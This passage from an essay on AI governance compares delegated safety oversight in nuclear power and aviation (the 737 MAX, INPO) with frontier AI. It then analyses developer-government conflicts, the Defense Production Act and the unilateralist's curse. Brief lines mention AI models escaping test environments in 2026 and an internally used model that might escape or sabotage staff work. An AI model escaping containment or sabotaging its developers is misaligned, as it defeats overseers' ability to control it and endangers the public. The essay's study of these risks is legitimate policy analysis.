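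After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did. The American grounding lasted 20 months.

### The 2020 reform

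In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The main changes were:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command, and can face penalties for hiding it.
- The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf.
- Managers may not interfere with those employees' work.
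- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions about critical new features.

These changes addressed specific failures in the approval of the MAX. The FAA still delegates much of its work, because it would need far more engineers to do everything itself.

Boeing soon negotiated over another part of the law, which would have stopped the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew alerting system after December 2022. Boeing was late in certifying two more versions of the MAX and said it might cancel one of them. Congress removed the deadline for those aircraft in exchange for other safety improvements across the whole MAX fleet. As with Price-Anderson, legislators used a company's urgent request to obtain something for the public.

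The law has not ended the pressure inside Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. That October, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that the FAA still had weaknesses in its oversight of Boeing's production and struggled to deal with allegations of undue pressure.

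### When delegation worked

| | AEC and reactor companies, to 1974 | NRC and INPO, after 1979 | FAA and Boeing, before the MAX crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent knowledge | Expert advisers, whom the AEC could overrule | Resident inspectors and experienced peers | FAA did not fully understand MCAS |
| Liability | Capped, mostly at taxpayers' expense | Capped, but shared among reactor owners | Boeing bore its own losses |
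| Promotion and regulation | Same agency | Separate agencies | Formally separate, but managers often sided with Boeing |
| Power to stop | Available, but the AEC feared delay | NRC used it | FAA waited until after the second crash |

Delegation worked best when someone outside the firm could recognise a mistake in its safety case. INPO's inspectors could do this because they had run similar plants. The FAA could not do it for MCAS, partly because it depended on Boeing's employees to identify what was important. But knowledge was not enough by itself, as the AEC's commissioners approved the breeder reactor even though their advisers had seen the problem with it in 1956.

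Liability had mixed effects. Boeing's managers cut corners under pressure from a competitor even though the company had a great deal to lose, since the MAX was its best-selling jet. Airbus had neither a reason nor a right to check Boeing's work. American reactor owners have a reason to check one another's plants, because they would help pay for an accident at any of them, and they have the right to do so through INPO inspections. Without inspections, sharing liability would only spread the cost of an accident.

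The AEC's history is good evidence for separating promotion from regulation, but the FAA's shows that separating them by law may change little in practice. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, more than a decade before Boeing began developing the 737 MAX.

A regulator can lose its independence from politicians as well as from industry. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due within 18 months. The next month he dismissed one of its commissioners, the first such dismissal in the agency's history, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that the current reforms have made the agency more efficient, but warn that badly targeted changes could undermine public confidence.

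Firms took the rest of the oversight system seriously because regulators could close a plant or ground an aircraft. Peach Bottom's owner took INPO's criticisms much more seriously after the NRC had shut the plant down. When the FAA hesitated to ground the 737 MAX, foreign regulators grounded it, which shows the value of giving more than one authority this power.

These cases cannot show how much each condition contributed, because the nuclear industry changed several things at once after Three Mile Island. Accidents also attract investigators, so historians know far more about cases where delegation failed than about the many aircraft that manufacturers' employees helped certify without incident.

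### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit depends on decades of data about how often parts fail. AI developers have no such data. They also cannot estimate overall risk by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts, because copies of a model share the same flaws. Using a second copy to check the first therefore gives less protection than adding a second sensor. Aircraft designers mostly plan for accidents, whereas many of the dangers from AI come from people who deliberately search for weaknesses.

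Nuclear power in the 1950s is a closer match to frontier AI. Brookhaven experts' estimates of the likelihood of a disaster differed by a factor of 10,000, and companies were scaling up faster than anyone could test. Even a hundred plants running for 40 years without a severe accident would show, with 95% confidence, only that each plant's annual risk was below about 1 in 1,300.

Nuclear plants and airlines can learn from near misses. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew regain control. The captain did not record how, so the next crew did not know. A better report might have saved 189 lives, because the aircraft flew with the same fault the next day. AI developers have near misses too, such as the escapes from test environments in 2026, but a report about one model may be of little use if its successor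 behaves differently.

An even greater obstacle is that AI models change faster than reactors or aircraft. The owners of the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire applied for a construction permit in 1973 and received an operating licence in 1990. Boeing had been making versions of the 737 for half a century when the FAA approved the MAX, but a frontier model may be out of date within months. The NRC took seven years after Three Mile Island to settle its safety goals, and an AI regulator that took as long would be setting limits for models no longer in use. The backfit rule would also be hard to copy, because it protects owners who expect to run the same plant for decades, while AI developers change their models often.

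Stopping a model can be easier than grounding aircraft. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for all its customers at once, whereas airlines had to park hundreds of aircraft around the world. But stopping a model is harder if its developer has published the weights or thieves have copied them, because no regulator can recall every copy.

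## When developer and government disagree

When nuclear and aviation regulators disagreed with firms, it was usually because the firm wanted to go ahead and the regulator could ask for more proof. With frontier AI, the government sometimes wants to go further than the developer. An arrangement that restrains a reckless company may not restrain reckless officials, so it has to address both, whether the developer is a state contractor, an independent authority or a regulated firm.

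### The government wants a use that the developer thinks is too dangerous

Suppose the military wants a model to choose targets without human approval, but the developer's tests show that the model too often mistakes civilians for soldiers. A developer acting as a contractor that had accepted the work would warn the military and then comply. A developer acting as an independent authority would refuse, which is better because it has good evidence of the danger and the victims of a mistake would have had no say. A regulated firm could also refuse if the law sets a maximum level of risk but doesn't require firms to accept that much.

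When a developer refuses a military use of its model, the military may lose a tool it needs. The developer can make this less likely by stating its limits before it signs a contract and by giving the military several months to change suppliers. The government can then buy from someone else, but it may also try to force the developer to cooperate.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct private industry for national defence. When Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026, he was probably relying on Title I, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. Title I contains two main powers:

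- **Priority orders** move the government to the front of the queue for something a company already sells. Agencies use them regularly, including for software.
- **Compelled contracts and allocation** let the president make a company accept work, and distribute goods and services on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War but has made little use of the allocation power since.

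A priority order would get a model to the military sooner without removing the developer's limits. The government would need the broader powers to remove those limits, and its chances in court would depend on what it demanded.

If the government wanted the same model without the usage policy, it could argue that the product was unchanged and only the terms of sale differed. The developer could reply that its limits are part of the service it sells. Rozenshtein thinks both arguments are plausible, but the law's sweeping language about conditions arguably favours the government, in his view.

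A government demand to retrain the model so that it stopped refusing requests would be much closer to ordering a new product. Some agencies believe they can make companies accept contracts for products the companies don't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, replies that if Congress intended to allow this, it should have said so clearly. A federal regulation also lets companies reject priority orders for items they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. However, the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, which favours the government.

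An order to switch off the filters around a model would fall in between. The developer would not have to train anything, but it might have to supply a version it sells to nobody else.

No court has decided these questions. In Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, one expert said the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it produce something the company considered unsafe.

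According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), before using Title I the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the military cannot meet its needs in another way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A president could have made this finding more easily in February, when Claude was the only frontier model available for classified work, than after the Department made agreements with eight companies in May.

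The Act is also temporary. As of September, it was due to expire in December 2026, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026). A House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend it to 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit may be weaker than it sounds, because the president decides when to declare a national emergency.

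Because disobeying an order can be a crime, a developer that received one would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend it. But a president may never need to issue an order. As Rozenshtein points out, a credible threat can change a company's behaviour even if the order would fail in court.

### Apple and the FBI

The closest precedent for forced retraining comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. Rozenshtein recounts that a magistrate judge in New York refused the request, reasoning that Congress had decided against granting the power the FBI wanted.

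A judge in California had ordered Apple to help unlock a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The government dropped both cases after getting into the phones by other means, so no higher court decided whether the government could compel a company to write code.

Like Apple in its dispute with the FBI, a developer ordered to retrain its model would have to build something that defeats its own safeguards. But the Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion, so Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger case than the FBI had.

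A developer could also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment by making the developer express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic choices about content are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far this principle extends.

Even a government that won in court would need the developer's engineers to build a model without refusals. It would then have to trust a model made by people who objected to making it, which would be hard for a government that has argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version of Claude. Such a model would also be more dangerous if stolen.

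### Nationalisation

The government could end the disagreement by taking over the developer, but a president would probably need authority from Congress to do so. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without such authority. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes.

Buying a frontier developer outright would be extremely expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), while the Department's entire 2027 budget request under the Defense Production Act was about $30 billion. The government could buy a minority stake for less, but this might not give it control, and the House bill would put conditions on using the Act for such investments.

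Public ownership would stop private executives from taking risks for profit, but it would make one organisation responsible for both advancing the technology and restraining it, as the Atomic Energy Commission was for nuclear power. It would also remove the private developer, the only party able to refuse a dangerous government request. Employees could still resign, and if enough of them did, the government would own the models but lack the people who know how to build the next ones.

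### The developer wants a release that the government thinks is too dangerous

When a developer wants to release a model and the government objects, it is better to treat the developer as a regulated firm, which must wait until a public body is satisfied. The developer earns money from the release, while many of the people at risk have never dealt with the company. A developer acting as an independent authority would release the model anyway. A contractor would obey the government, but its contract might not cover the civilian version.

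Officials can be wrong or slow. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, yet the order interrupted a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrew the controls based on an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Other developers can't tell from either explanation what standard their own models must meet.

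The government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the request "bad news", and officials cleared a broad release about two weeks later. Developers could plan for such reviews if the government published its standard and deadlines and let them appeal to a court.

### Officials would misuse the model

Suppose officials want to use a model to track the president's critics. A contractor might have no grounds to refuse a lawful request, and a regulated firm gets little help if its regulator answers to the same officials. A developer acting as an independent authority handles this case better because it can refuse. But the public then has to rely on unelected executives to judge officials' motives, often with little information.

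Officials could also abuse their control over releases. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, offers hypothetical examples. In one, the administration gives the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election while excluding the Democrats. In another, the president blocks one company's model but clears one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Because the government's review framework is secret, outsiders might not notice such abuse.

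A right to refuse is worth little if the government can ruin a company for using it. OpenAI says it could end its contract if the Department of War broke the terms. Duffy points out in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that Anthropic also thought it was free to walk away. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that blacklisting one company shows many others what the government will do to get its way.

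Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk. Courts have set some limits. Judge Lin blocked the broadest measures against Anthropic within a month, although the D.C. Circuit later upheld a narrower exclusion.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. Whichever law the president uses, it wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and perhaps to give itself the power to override the decision. These checks could slow an urgent response, but a law could let officials act first and then require them to justify the order to a judge within days.

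### Executives would misuse the model

A developer's executives could use an unreleased model to break into a rival's network or to manipulate the politicians who regulate them. If the company is its own authority, the people doing this also decide whether it is acceptable. Regulation handles this better, because inspectors can look for misuse and employees can report it to someone outside the company. Making the company a state contractor helps only if the government can see how the company uses the model for its own purposes.

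Letting inspectors examine a company's best model may give officials the means to misuse it. A record of who used the model and for what purpose would reduce the risk of misuse by both officials and company executives, provided neither group could alter it alone. A court or congressional committee could then examine the record if it suspected either side.

### A dangerous model stays inside the company

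A company can avoid most release rules by keeping its model internal. Its staff can still use the model to write software, run experiments and build a more capable successor. If the model escapes or sabotages their work, it could endanger the public.

Current rules poorly cover developers' internal use of their models. The August framework provides for federal reviews of models close to launch, and the EU's AI Act exempts much research done before a model goes on the market. The June export order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers, but it did not restrict how American employees used the models.

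Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses that happen out of public view. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Disclosure would help officials find dangerous uses, but they would need a separate power to stop them.

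It is again better to treat developers as regulated firms, but only if their duties start when a model becomes dangerous rather than when they decide to sell it. For example, a regulator could require developers to notify it before they let a model that has crossed a capability threshold do research without close supervision. This would slow some research, including safety research, and give officials access to developers' most valuable secrets, which foreign spies might then steal from the regulator.

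Strict rules that cover only release could make the problem worse. A company that needs approval to sell a model but not to use it internally has a reason to keep its most powerful models for itself.

### Two governments give conflicting orders

Some conflicts are easy to resolve. If Europe forbids a model and the United States allows it, a developer can obey both governments by selling it only in the United States, although an American customer could still use the model for a cyberattack that harms Europeans.

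A conflict over access is harder to resolve. European officials have the power to evaluate frontier models, but Conner lists as an open question whether the secret American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The order on Fable 5 barred access by any foreign national, which would seem to include a European evaluator. If Europe demanded a model that the United States had forbidden the company to share, the company could not obey both and might have to leave the European market.

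When governments give conflicting orders, a contractor would follow the government that employs it, so people in other countries would bear a risk that their own governments had rejected. An independent authority would choose which order to follow, and might pick the more profitable one. A regulated firm that follows the stricter limit whenever it can obey both governments would handle the conflict better, though a government could then use a strict limit to protect its own companies from foreign competition. If the firm cannot obey both, only an agreement between the governments can resolve the conflict.

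### A right to refuse, but not to compel

A rule letting either the developer or the government refuse added risk would handle many of these cases. Under it, a developer could not release a model over a regulator's objection, and the government could not force a developer to remove safeguards or supply a model for a use the developer considered too dangerous.

An American company cannot sell a new drug without approval from the Food and Drug Administration, but approval does not oblige the company to sell it. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested a similar licensing system for AI in 2026, but the technology industry and other White House officials resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

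| Case | Result under the rule | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Government wants a dangerous use | The developer can refuse | A competitor may agree |
| Developer wants a dangerous release | The regulator can refuse | The regulator may be wrong or slow |
| Officials would misuse the model | The developer can refuse | Officials may punish it |
| Executives would misuse the model | The regulator can refuse | It may not know about the misuse |
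| Model stays inside the company | The regulator can refuse only if the rule covers internal use | Secret use is hard to detect |
| Governments give conflicting orders | Each can refuse a release in its own territory | One may demand access that the other forbids |

The rule needs a clear definition of "added risk". If the military already depends on a model, the developer should have to give notice before switching it off. The rule would usually allow the government to end a supplier's contract, or to place a priority order for a model that the developer already sells, with its safeguards intact. It would not allow the government to threaten the supplier's unrelated business, because a company that faces ruin is hardly free to refuse.

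### The unilateralist's curse

The case for requiring two approvals rests partly on probability. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. If they act independently, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, for example, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do so in 1859. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

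This happens even when everyone wants what is best for society and people are no more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic. Commercial pressure to release would make it worse.

Suppose *N* developers can each release a harmful model, and each wrongly clears it with probability *p*. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five developers and a 10% error rate, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

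Suppose a release also needs approval from a public body that makes the same mistake 10% of the time. The chance of a harmful release falls to 10% of 41%, or about 4%. This assumes the body makes one judgement that applies to all five developers. If it judged each developer's model independently, the figure would be about 5%.

The second check also stops some good models. If the developer and the public body each wrongly reject a good model 10% of the time, the two checks together block it 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), compared with 10% for the developer's check alone. The public loses less if any of the five developers could supply the same benefit. At least one developer would almost always clear a good model, so the public would miss out only about 10% of the time, almost always because of the public body's errors.

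Whether the extra safety justifies blocking more good models depends on how common and how harmful the bad models are. Suppose one model in ten is harmful. With a single developer, a second check prevents 9 in 100 harmful releases and blocks another 9 in 100 good ones. Since good models are nine times as common, the check is worthwhile only if a harmful release does more than nine times as much damage as a good release does good. With five developers able to release equivalent models, the check prevents about 37 in 100 harmful releases and blocks 10 in 100 good ones, so it is worthwhile if the damage is more than about 2.4 times the benefit. Public approval therefore becomes more valuable as more companies reach the frontier.

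Developers can reduce the unilateralist's curse without a public body. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each developer ask what it would conclude if it knew everyone else thought the action was a mistake. In one of their models, a person deciding alone should act whenever the estimated value is above zero, but when four people could act, each should wait until the estimate is one standard deviation above zero. Scientists have also agreed to wait as a group. In 1974, American microbiologists paused some genetic engineering research until they could settle on safety guidelines.

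The same arithmetic applies when a government wants help with something abusive. If five developers each have a 90% chance of refusing, the government has a 41% chance of finding at least one willing supplier. A single developer's right to refuse is therefore weak protection against misuse, and a law that binds every developer would be much stronger. But mistaken refusals would rarely deprive the military of a beneficial use. If each developer wrongly refused 10% of the time, all five would do so in only one case in 100,000, compared with one in ten for a sole supplier.

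*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues, by contrast, that unilateral action has mostly helped humanity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who defied their contemporaries often brought about progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. Frontier developers have strong commercial reasons to act, so excessive deference is unlikely to be their main problem. Ellsberg's case better supports protecting employees who warn the public than letting a company override a regulator.

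### When both sides make the same mistake

The fall from 41% to 4% depends on the errors being independent. If the developers and the public body all rely on the same faulty test, the second approval may add very little. The table shows what happens if each party still makes mistakes 10% of the time but some or all of those mistakes have a common cause.

| Source of mistakes | Harmful release, five developers alone | Harmful release, with public approval | One developer's good model blocked by the two checks |
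|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 41% | 4% | 19% |
| Half from a flaw that everyone shares | 28% | 6% | 15% |
| All from a flaw that everyone shares | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Shared mistakes make the developers less dangerous as a group, because they tend to reject the same harmful models. But shared mistakes also make the public body less useful, and in the last row it catches nothing the developers missed.

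A regulator is less likely to repeat a developer's mistakes if it writes some of its own tests and uses intelligence that companies do not have. Adding reviewers who repeat the developer's tests would help much less. But independent tests cannot correct for interests that the regulator and developer share. In the earlier $2 trillion example, a better test would not have stopped the firm or the national government from approving the release, because each ignored much of the harm.

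### When refusing is dangerous

A double veto works best when it is safe to do nothing. In the earlier hospital example, suppose attackers are about to exploit the software flaw and only one company's model can repair it in time. If the company and the regulator must both agree, and each independently wrongly refuses 10% of the time, hospitals would go without help in 19% of such emergencies. If five bodies had to agree, the figure would be 41%.

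When any member of a group can block a good plan, the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto most resolutions. Giving more people a veto over AI would therefore prevent some disasters and make others more likely.

A limited release is a middle option between doing nothing and giving the model to everyone. The developer could repair the software itself or give the model only to the hospitals' security teams, as Anthropic did with other organisations through Project Glasswing. The regulator could allow this quickly while still reviewing a general release.

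If the developer still refused, a narrow exception to the rule against compulsion might be justified. A court could order the company to use its existing model for the repair, with the safeguards in place, for a few days and at the government's expense. The order would not allow officials to demand retraining or use the model for anything else. Even this order would override the judgement of the people who know the model best, and they might be right that using it would make the attack worse.

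The exception could also become so broad that the rule has little effect. A government that believes it is in a race with China could describe almost any delay as dangerous, and a developer could use the same argument to demand approval for a risky release. Someone other than the party asking for the exception would have to decide whether the emergency was real.
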